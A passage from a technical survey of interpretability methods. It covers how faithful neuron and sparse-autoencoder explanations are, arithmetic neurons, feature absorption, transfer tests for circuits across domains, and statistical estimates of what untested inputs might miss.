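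*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates the difference with a neuron that fires on pets. Suppose it fires on all 200 mentions of cats and all 800 mentions of dogs in a sample of text, and on nothing else.

| Explanation | Inputs that fit | Fit and fire | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cats" | 200 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| "Pets" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| "Animals" | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 100% |

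An auditor who believed the first explanation might test it by writing a hundred new sentences about cats. The neuron would fire on every one, though the explanation misses 80% of its activity. To discover that the neuron also fires on text about dogs, the auditor has to collect inputs on which it fires and check how many are about cats.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured both quantities on real explanations. An OpenAI team had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 descriptions from the highest-scoring 0.6%.

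In the precision test, another language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. In the recall test, the model judged whether the description fitted text from a large corpus on which the neuron fired. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so even these descriptions missed half of the firing in the test. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

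The original scores did not predict this. Among the 300 neurons, GPT-4's score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 from the new test. One reason is that GPT-4's score used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but this error can lower the score only if "2001" appears in a random excerpt. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%.

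The researchers also asked whether groups of neurons with similar descriptions did better. They trained a simple classifier to detect the described concept from 16 such neurons, and F1 rose to 0.73. But 16 random neurons from a layer reached 0.69, so the descriptions helped little in finding the neurons that carry a concept.

Descriptions of SAE latents can fail in the same way. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines two such descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of latents. One latent was labeled "web development instructions", but text written to fit that label didn't activate it. Another was described as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. If all its strongest examples contain "Hates", a general rule about verbs fits them as well as the narrow rule does.

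### Sensitivity without a description

Precision may be low because the description is bad or because the latent fires unreliably on a concept that the description gets right. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these causes by leaving out the description. They give a language model 15 excerpts on which the latent fires, including the ten on which it fires most strongly, and ask for ten new texts like them. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

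They applied this to an SAE with a million latents, trained on layer 12 of the small model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. But of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

Flaws in the new texts do not explain the failures. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

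Larger SAEs had less reliable latents: average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages may be too high, because Tian and colleagues could test only latents with at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and they dropped those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The two filters removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs, including rare ones that would particularly matter to an auditor worried about rare behaviour.

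High sensitivity also doesn't rule out a second input domain, because the new texts imitate examples the researchers already have, most of them the strongest. If the pets neuron's 15 examples were all about cats, the new texts would be too, and its sensitivity would be 100%.

### Neurons that share out arithmetic

Low recall can mean that a neuron does more than its description covers. When precision is low, another component may be handling the inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. Arithmetic is a good place to look for components that split a task this way, because researchers can test a neuron on nearly every pair of small numbers.

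In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The model computes the answer in the feed-forward blocks of its second half, where about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce it. They plotted each important neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt, and many plots showed a simple rule. For example, one neuron is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to results that leave a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, or to a pattern in just one of the two numbers in the prompt.

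None of these neurons computes the subtraction alone, but several together can pick out an answer. For 226 − 68, one neuron boosts every answer from 150 to 180, another might boost even numbers, and the correct answer, 158, gets a small boost from each. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*. It is domain partitioning with heavy overlap, since every prompt falls into the domains of many neurons.

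The important neurons also differ between operators. About 45% of those for each operator mattered only for that operator, so a study of addition would miss many of the neurons that matter for division.

The team tested the account by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fitted the rule, and by less on other prompts. The model could still answer many of the prompts that fitted the rule, partly because neurons with other rules also supported the right answer. Some neurons also did not fire on prompts that fitted their own rule.

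An automatic procedure assigned at least one rule to 91% of the important neurons, but it required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron most and the prompts that fitted the rule. A labeled neuron could therefore still do a good deal that its label didn't explain. All the prompts were arithmetic, too, so the study can't show whether these neurons mostly do other things on ordinary text, like the components in Olah's anecdote.

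### Ranges or digits

The rules may be parts of something simpler. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. In one demonstration, while the model was solving 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model then answered 573, with only the last digit changed.

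In Llama 3 8B, replacing one digit's group of neurons during addition produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were about half as high in the 70-billion-parameter version. About 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the three groups. These results are good evidence that different neurons influence different digits, but not that each group is a small, self-contained mechanism.

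Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the two accounts fit together. They found a neuron in the hundreds group that prefers results from 900 to 999, and it may really be a neuron for a 9 in the hundreds place. Both descriptions cover exactly the same three-digit answers, so testing on those answers cannot show which is right. Testing on 1,950 could, because it has a 9 in the hundreds place but is outside the range. This part of the study was a small, informal look at the top neurons in each group.

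### The same sums in words and code

The 2024 study used only arithmetic problems written in symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems in symbols, in words and in Python code. They ranked the neurons in each format by how much they affected the answer. The overlap between formats was highest among the top 50–100 neurons per layer and fell as they included more, so the most important neurons tend to be shared across formats and the less important ones specific to one format.

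The researchers then took problems that Llama 3 8B solved in one format but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

This shows that later layers can use these neurons' output the same way regardless of format. It is weaker evidence that the neurons follow the same rules in each format, because the copied activations came from a run in which the model had already computed the right answer.

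A more direct test applied the 2024 labelling procedure to the shared neurons in each format separately. On average, only 30.6% of them received exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats. The figure was 54% for addition and 20% for multiplication. Exact agreement is a strict standard because a neuron can have several labels. Any two formats shared about 75% of a neuron's labels on average. But the test left out neurons that mattered in only one format, and including them would have lowered the agreement.

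Naganna and colleagues conclude that arithmetic is "largely form-invariant at the neuron level". A safer conclusion is that a core of neurons takes part in all three formats, often with partly different roles. An auditor who had explained these neurons using symbolic inputs should expect to add to the explanations for code. The neuron results don't settle whether whole circuits carry over between arithmetic tasks.

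### Latents that take over each other's inputs

SAE latents can divide inputs in a way that is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on most words that begin with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", fires instead.

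The researchers call this *feature absorption*. It arises because training rewards an SAE for rebuilding the model's activations with as little latent activity as possible. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" correspond to two perpendicular directions, each of length 1. There are two ways to rebuild the activation for "short":

- Two latents, one per direction, each fire with a strength of 1. The total activity is 2.
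- One latent points along the sum of the two directions and fires with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent has to stay silent, since otherwise its direction would count twice.

Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. Its penalty is also lower in SAEs that penalize the number of active latents, because that number falls from 2 to 1.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this cause in an artificial test by training a small SAE on activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature appeared only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

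In Gemma, ablation showed that latent 1085 had taken over encoding the first letter of "short". Removing it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

The strongest examples don't show any of this. For latent 6510 they are all words beginning with S, and for latent 1085 they are all forms of "short", so both labels look right. The coverage formula doesn't show it either, because latent 6510 has no effect on "short", so that word drops out of its C. The label for latent 1085 is correct about when it fires but omits part of what it does.

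Absorption can leave gaps in whole domains as well as single words. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numbers that stops firing on dates and percentages once the SAE has separate latents for those. An auditor who used the number latent to find every passage where the model handles quantities would miss the dates and percentages. Similar gaps could affect anything built on latents, including the descriptions of experts in *RouterInterp*.

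Not every division between latents is a problem. In another of Gemma's SAEs, one latent fires on words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on words that begin with a capital "L". This is *feature splitting*, and a researcher can easily describe both latents. With absorption, the general latent has exceptions that look arbitrary, so a correct description of it would have to list them.

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained a separate classifier to read a word's first letter from the model's activations. They then looked for words that the classifier got right but the letter's own latents missed, and used ablation to check whether a single other latent was responsible. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the score with ten words that start with S. If the main latent fires on seven and other latents take over the remaining three, absorption is 30%.

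Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds trained by other researchers, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher than the measured rate, which excludes cases where several latents took over together or where the main latent fired weakly.

Latents can also fail to fire because some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents on each token. In these SAEs, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, stronger latents can displace one that would otherwise fire. Whether it fires then depends on what else is in the text.

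An auditor needs to know about both the division among the arithmetic neurons and the division between latents 6510 and 1085, but only the first is evidence of how the model works, because the neurons are part of the model. The division between the latents comes from training the SAE, so it isn't evidence that the model itself treats "short" differently from other S-words.

First letters are easy to check because each word's spelling gives the right answer. An auditor relying on a latent for deception would need a comparable set of labelled examples to find which deceptive statements it misses, and those statements may be of a kind nobody thought to include.

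## Testing whether an explanation carries over from one domain to another

Suppose a prompt says that the capital of France is Rome, then asks for the capital of France. A language model can answer Rome, as the prompt says, or Paris, as it learned in training. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for attention heads that influence this choice. They measured whether each head's output favoured the memorised capital or the one in the prompt. When they weakened a head that favoured the memorised capital, the model gave that answer less often.

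A head that seemed to favour memory over the prompt in a test on capital cities generalised poorly to questions on a wider range of subjects, and an analysis of the weights linked the identified heads closely to geography. The test couldn't have revealed this limit, because every question was about geography.

A *transfer test* looks for such limits by taking an explanation built on one domain and measuring its faithfulness on another.

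### The same heads on other subjects

The 2025 reproducibility study *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* repeated this kind of analysis on prompts about several subjects. One prompt, for example, states that Australia's official language is Indonesian and then asks for the language. The researchers measured how much each head favoured the false answer over the true one, then compared prompts whose answers were places, languages or organisations.

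In GPT-2 Small, the effects of L10H7 (the copy suppression head) and other heads varied in size with the kind of answer. But each of the main heads had an effect in the same direction for every kind of answer.

Pythia-6.9B showed larger differences. Its head L24H5 favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. The head's average effect over the whole dataset was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have dismissed it.

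The variation in L10H7 doesn't count against copy suppression as an explanation, because the model may have a weaker tendency to copy some kinds of answer. In the coverage formula, e(x) can differ between domains while a(x) stays high. The reversal in L24H5 is harder to explain with a single simple function.

The study also directly tested whether two explanations of L10H7 and similar heads carry over. One is that the heads suppress false statements, and the other is that they suppress copying whether or not the statement is true. Both explanations fit the original prompts, where the statement is always false. When the researchers increased tenfold the attention that two of GPT-2's heads gave to the false answer, the number of true answers rose from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000.

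They then replaced the false statements with true ones. Strengthening the heads should have made little difference if they suppressed only falsehoods. Instead, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 70% of the time at the same setting. So the first explanation failed on the new prompts and the second held.

### Reading a transfer table

With more than two domains, researchers can run the test in every direction at once. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao did this for circuits:

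1. They collected prompts for each domain and set some aside for testing.
2. They found a circuit on the remaining prompts from each domain.
3. They measured every circuit's faithfulness on every domain's test prompts.
4. They put the scores in a table, with a row for each circuit and a column for each test domain.

Their faithfulness score is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is how far the right answer's logit exceeds that of a wrong answer, on average. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with the circuit's connections ablated too. A score of 1 matches the full model, and a score of 0 is no better than having no circuit. Scores can fall outside this range.

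One of their tasks is *entity binding*. The prompt lists objects and the boxes that contain them, then asks what is in one of the boxes. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on lists of eight objects when the question was about the first or eighth object.

| Circuit found on | Tested on first object | Tested on eighth object |
|---|---|---|
| First object | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Eighth object | 1.22 | 0.93 |

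The comparison that matters is within a column, because the test prompts are then the same. On questions about the eighth object, the circuit found on the first scored 0.27, while the eighth's own circuit scored 0.93. This is a shortfall of 0.66. (The paper's text describes it as one circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but its full results give that circuit 0.80 on its own prompts.)

Some differences in score arise by chance, so Rai and colleagues estimated a margin of error for each domain. They drew two random resamples of the test prompts, compared the circuit's scores on them, and repeated this 2,000 times. In 95% of the comparisons, the two scores differed by less than this margin. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two domains' margins. The typical margin was 0.056.

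The eighth object's circuit passed because the rule only excludes scores below 0.80, and it scored 1.22. But a score that high also means the circuit doesn't match the model, so an auditor should check for large overshoots as well.

### Variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues applied this test to 32 variants of four tasks: the names task, entity binding, addition and continuing a repeated sequence. They compared pairs of variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of people in the sentence or whether it used names or letters. This gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

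| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About a third of the pairs transferred both ways, so a good score on one version of a task often didn't predict a good score on another. But 101 of the 136 pairs came from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. Circuits for repeated sequences transferred every time.

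The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for variants of a task. Three of them come from replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X", which caused failures in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on labels. The circuit found on labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the circuit found on names.

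The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. In some cases, however, transfer is one-way because one of the circuits is poor. In Qwen, the circuit found on lists of three objects scored only 0.41 on its own test prompts. Circuits found on other lengths of list scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on those prompts, so they all passed. The three-object circuit fell well short on every other length. All six pairs involving it therefore count as one-way transfer, but they are weak evidence about whether the mechanisms differ.

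An auditor should therefore check each circuit's score on its own domain before reading anything into its scores elsewhere.

### One circuit for two tasks

An explanation found on a dataset that combines several domains still needs a transfer test. Rai and colleagues found three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each containing 5% of the model's connections, using data from addition, entity binding and an equal mixture of the two.

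| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, but neither single-task circuit explained the other task. A researcher with only the mixed dataset could easily have concluded that a single mechanism serves both tasks.

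The connections, however, suggest that the mixed circuit is largely a combination of parts from the two single-task circuits. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% were in neither.

These percentages also show that a faithfulness score only loosely constrains which connections a circuit contains. The mixed circuit is the same size as the addition circuit but has only 43% of its connections, so more than half were replaced, yet it scored the same on addition.

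The mixing effect appeared in all ten combinations of task pair and model that the researchers tested with their main method, and in seven of nine tested with a cruder way of estimating which connections matter. In one of the exceptions, the circuit found on the same mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so a circuit found on a mixed dataset can still do poorly on one of its domains.

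The proportion of each domain in the dataset also matters. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit found on a mixture of the names task and repeated sequences matched the dedicated names circuit once names made up 40% of the data. At 30%, it reached 88% of the dedicated circuit's score. A circuit could score much lower on a domain that makes up only 1% of an auditor's dataset.

### Grouping inputs before looking for circuits

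Most methods for finding circuits score each connection on each prompt and then average over the whole dataset. If different prompts rely on different connections, averaging hides this. Rai and colleagues propose to sort the prompts into groups first:

1. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total contribution.
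3. Compress these patterns to 20 numbers per prompt and put prompts with similar patterns in the same group.
4. Find a separate circuit for each group.

The grouping doesn't use any labels for the prompts, so it could reveal a division that the auditor hadn't thought of.

In GPT-2 Small, the method sorted a mix of prompts from the names task and repeated sequences into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. The circuits for one task's groups were close to useless on the other task.

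Within a single task, the results were mixed. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer both ways, the method put most prompts from the two variants in different groups. The groups' circuits showed a clear split between the variants in four of the seven cases, while random groups of prompts showed a split in two cases. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by contribution did not consistently beat random grouping.

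This makes the method a reasonable way to generate hypotheses about large differences, but it detects subtle ones poorly. In the tests within a task, the researchers also specified the number of groups, which an auditor wouldn't know. Someone still has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common.

### Circuits that only look specialised

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these findings. In their copying task, the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data.

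The study used five conditions, consisting of four bands of word frequency and a control sample drawn from all four. For each condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it found three circuits, each on a fresh set of prompts, for a total of 75 circuits.

At first the circuits looked specialised. Two circuits from the same band shared more connections than two from different bands, in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. But the circuits did almost as well on other bands as on their own:

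| Model | Average accuracy on own band | On other bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 86% |

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*: the circuits differ in structure, but there's no reliable sign that they compute different things.

They argue that the model has several routes to the same answer. Their search method removes connections one at a time when doing so does little harm. If either of two connections would do, a small difference in the data can decide which one the search keeps. Repeated searches on the same band support this account. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three searches, but the resulting circuits worked about equally well on each other's prompts.

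Another test swapped a model's internal state between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time. Swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one band.

The averages hide one difference. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the greater size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the connections that the others use. When they repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, the imbalance reversed in four of the five models, which fits their explanation. Still, an auditor with only the common-word circuit would have seen it do noticeably worse on rare words.

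### Could the test have found a real difference?

A negative result means little if the test can't detect its target. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or look up an answer in a memorised table.

Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers and that the table depended on feed-forward blocks in the same layers. The researchers then ran their whole procedure on those six models.

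The summary measure starts with the connections that the circuits for all conditions share. It adds the connections attributed to one condition, then divides the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions by the gain on that condition. The result is 1 if the added connections help all conditions equally. It was between 0.81 and 0.97 for the frequency bands and −0.06 for the two rules, so connections for one rule did not improve accuracy on the other.

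The control shows that the method can detect a complete separation between two mechanisms, but not that it would detect a partial one in an ordinary language model.

The test seems to have added every connection outside the shared core, since accuracy rose to about the level of the full circuit in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added connections as unique to one band, but some also appear in other bands' circuits and would be expected to help there. The measure is therefore best read as a comparison of whole circuits, like the table above.

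The test could also have missed small effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It detected an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in every model, but the researchers consider this a side effect of ablating with activations from other prompts, because the advantage vanished when they ablated with zeros instead.

This argument is weaker than it sounds because using zeros left the three largest models close to failing the task altogether, so there was little advantage to measure. When the researchers used averages instead, the own-band advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points. This wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest the advantage is zero.

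The scoring method can also hide differences. Many studies keep all the outputs of any component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of its connections, which might make almost any circuit seem to transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping them all raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points.

### Why the two studies need not conflict

The two studies changed different things about the input. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one. Finding the eighth object in a list instead of the first, or tracking "Person X" instead of "Mary", could require different steps. So the model could reasonably use one mechanism in the first case and more than one in the second.

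The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both found that shared connections are a poor guide to whether a circuit will transfer. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58, so an auditor who compared lists of connections could easily mistake ordinary variation for a difference in mechanism.

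Each study includes a check that the other lacks. Rai and colleagues found one circuit per variant, so their margins of error account for the choice of test prompts but not for chance variation in the search. Repeating the search, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, would show how many of the one-way pairs appear again. The word-frequency study covers only two simple tasks in one family of models. Neither result allows an auditor to predict whether an explanation built on English will hold for Hindi.

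### The same parts can do different work

A circuit can get a perfect transfer score even if the explanation of one of its heads is wrong in the new domain, because the test keeps whatever each head in the circuit really outputs there. For example, head 10.2 of GPT-2 Small copies digits and continues web links, so it could belong to the circuits for both tasks. A circuit containing it might transfer well, but "this head copies digits" would still be wrong for links. A successful transfer shows that the same parts are enough in both domains, so the explanation of each part needs to be tested separately.

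Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit. In their circuits, a connection is either present or absent for the whole prompt, so two bands could use the same connection at different positions, or send different features through it, and still appear identical.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined what individual heads carry from one prompt to another. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of problem, including arithmetic, dates and clock times. It distinguishes four findings that researchers might use to support a claim about a head's role:

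- Removing the head harms performance.
- A simple classifier can read the requested operation from the head's activation.
- Restoring the activation in the same prompt repairs the harm.
- Moving the activation to a different prompt makes the model perform the original operation there.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one head met the first three conditions for clock times. Restoring its activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. This might suggest the head carries information about whether to add or subtract.

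Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding rise was 1.34. The head was therefore carrying general information about the other prompt, and there was no sign that it carried the instruction to add.

None of the heads tested this way transferred an operation cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, with 25 problems of each type.

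It's also unclear how sensitive the test is. As a check, Quirke used a *function vector*, an activation pattern averaged over examples of a task, which can make a model perform that task. It raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, a situation closer to the main test. In a small model trained for the purpose, a similar intervention overrode the prompt, but only one of three training runs produced a suitable signal to move.

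For an auditor, this test may be stricter than necessary. A head could do the same job in two prompts even if its activation from one is useless in the other, perhaps because later layers combine it with other information. Failing the test rules out the simple explanation that the head holds an instruction that works unchanged in both prompts, but it doesn't show that the head's job changes between domains.

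The controls are still useful in less demanding tests, such as Naganna and colleagues' test that copied neuron activations between arithmetic formats. Quirke compares prompts that have the same answer but different operations, which helps to show whether a copied activation carries the operation or only the answer.

### Simplified components outside their own data

A more direct test of an explanation is to replace the component with a simplified version and see whether the model still behaves the same on new domains. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to attention heads in small transformers.

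They first trained models to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To simplify an attention head, they collected its queries and keys on 1,000 training sequences and kept only the directions in which these varied most, much as Luger and colleagues did for their plots.

With just four directions, the simplified model agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for bracket arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original model still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. An auditor relying on the simplified model would have expected failures that didn't occur.

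Friedman and colleagues tried a different simplification, making the head put all its attention on the single best match. It worked well on new arrangements but failed in the opposite direction on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the real one. An auditor relying on it would have underestimated how often the real model makes mistakes.

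The researchers found similar gaps in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model's predictions matched the original's on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go, counting only cases that the original model got right. Agreement was consistently lower on the new languages. It was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

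The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which behaved like an induction head, reduced agreement on these predictions to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in an unseen language. The gaps were smaller for spaces and reserved words, where nearby characters may be enough to make the prediction. Averaging the transfer test over all characters would have understated the gap for repeated names.

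These models were small, and neither the models nor the simplifications were built using data in the new languages. Commercial models are usually trained on all the major programming languages, so the gap could be larger or smaller for them.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that including the new domain in the data used for the simplification might help. But the method keeps whatever varies most, so it can drop features that vary little but still matter. On the brackets task, the simplified head seemed to preserve whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lose finer distinctions that the model needed on harder sequences. Broader data might not restore those distinctions.

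## Estimating what the tested inputs left out

A transfer test checks only the domains that an auditor has thought of and can collect data for, so it can miss a domain where the explanation fails. To reason about untested inputs, the auditor can use the sample to estimate how much it missed, search for the inputs on which the explanation does worst, or try to prove a claim that covers every input.

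### Estimating the unseen share

Suppose an auditor collects 2,000 contexts in which a head matters and sorts them by what the head does in each. A few behaviours are common, and 24 occur exactly once. How likely is the next context to show a behaviour the auditor hasn't seen?

Statisticians call this probability the *missing mass*. The usual estimate is f₁/N, where f₁ is the number of classes that occur exactly once in a sample of size N. Here the estimate is 24/2,000, or 1.2%.

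Alan Turing devised the estimate while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, so it is called the *Good–Turing* estimate. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) reports that Turing had a simple argument for it, but Good later forgot the details.

If we remove one context at random from the sample of 2,000 and treat it as newly arrived, its behaviour is new only if none of the other 1,999 contexts shows it. This is true of 24 contexts, so the chance of a new behaviour is about 1.2%.

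The algebra gives the same result. If behaviour c has probability p_c, then N independent contexts all lack it with probability (1 − p_c)^N. The expected missing mass is therefore

E[M] = Σ p_c (1 − p_c)^N

with the sum running over all behaviours, seen or not. The chance that behaviour c occurs exactly once is N p_c (1 − p_c)^(N−1). Adding this up over all behaviours and dividing by N gives

E[f₁/N] = Σ p_c (1 − p_c)^(N−1)

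The two formulas differ only in the exponent. On average, the estimate is exactly right for a sample with one fewer context, so it is slightly too high for the real sample, by at most 1/N, or 0.05 percentage points here.

### How far off the estimate can be

An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong for a particular sample. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. (Kalai and colleagues need it because they tie a model's rate of invented facts, such as birthdays, to the share of such facts that appear only once in its training data.) With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true missing mass by no more than

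1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 95% confidence, γ is 0.05, and the margins are as follows.

| Contexts in the sample | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 11.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

So the missing mass for the head could be anywhere from 0 to 12.6%. The auditor would need about 257,000 contexts to reduce the margin to one percentage point.

This guarantee has to hold for every possible set of probabilities, so it is very cautious. Chang and colleagues compared two later guarantees of the same kind with approximate intervals from large-sample theory, which were much narrower. The simplest of these is

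f₁/N ± 1.96 √(f₁ + 2f₂) / N

where f₂ is the number of classes that occur exactly twice. If ten of the head's behaviours occurred twice, the interval would run from 0.55% to 1.85%. But nothing guarantees that it contains the true value 95% of the time. In simulations by Chang and colleagues, it did worse than an alternative when a few classes had nearly all the probability. An auditor who quotes the narrow interval should quote the guaranteed one beside it.

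### After a run of clean tests

Often the auditor already has an explanation and wants to know how often it fails. If it fails on a share q of contexts, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − q)^n. This chance drops below 5% once q is larger than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 2,000 tests, the bound is 0.15%.

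That figure is a share of inputs, and a small share of inputs can account for a large share of the head's effect. In the example that introduced the coverage formula, domain B made up 0.1% of tokens and 29% of the head's effect. A random sample of 2,000 tokens would contain nothing from B about 14% of the time, and the explanation would then pass every test.

Sampling only tokens on which the head matters helps a lot, since B makes up almost 5% of those. Sampling tokens in proportion to the head's effect on them would be better still, because the failure rate and the missing mass would then both be shares of the effect, as C is. However, the auditor would first have to measure the effect on a much larger pool of tokens.

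### Sampling each domain separately

An auditor who can name the domains in advance can make sure the rare ones are tested. Suppose a component has ten domains, the largest with 90% of inputs and the smallest with 0.1%, and the auditor has a budget of 3,000 tests. The auditor can draw one pooled sample or draw 300 inputs from each domain, which is called *stratified sampling*. The table shows what the auditor can conclude from each design if every test is clean.

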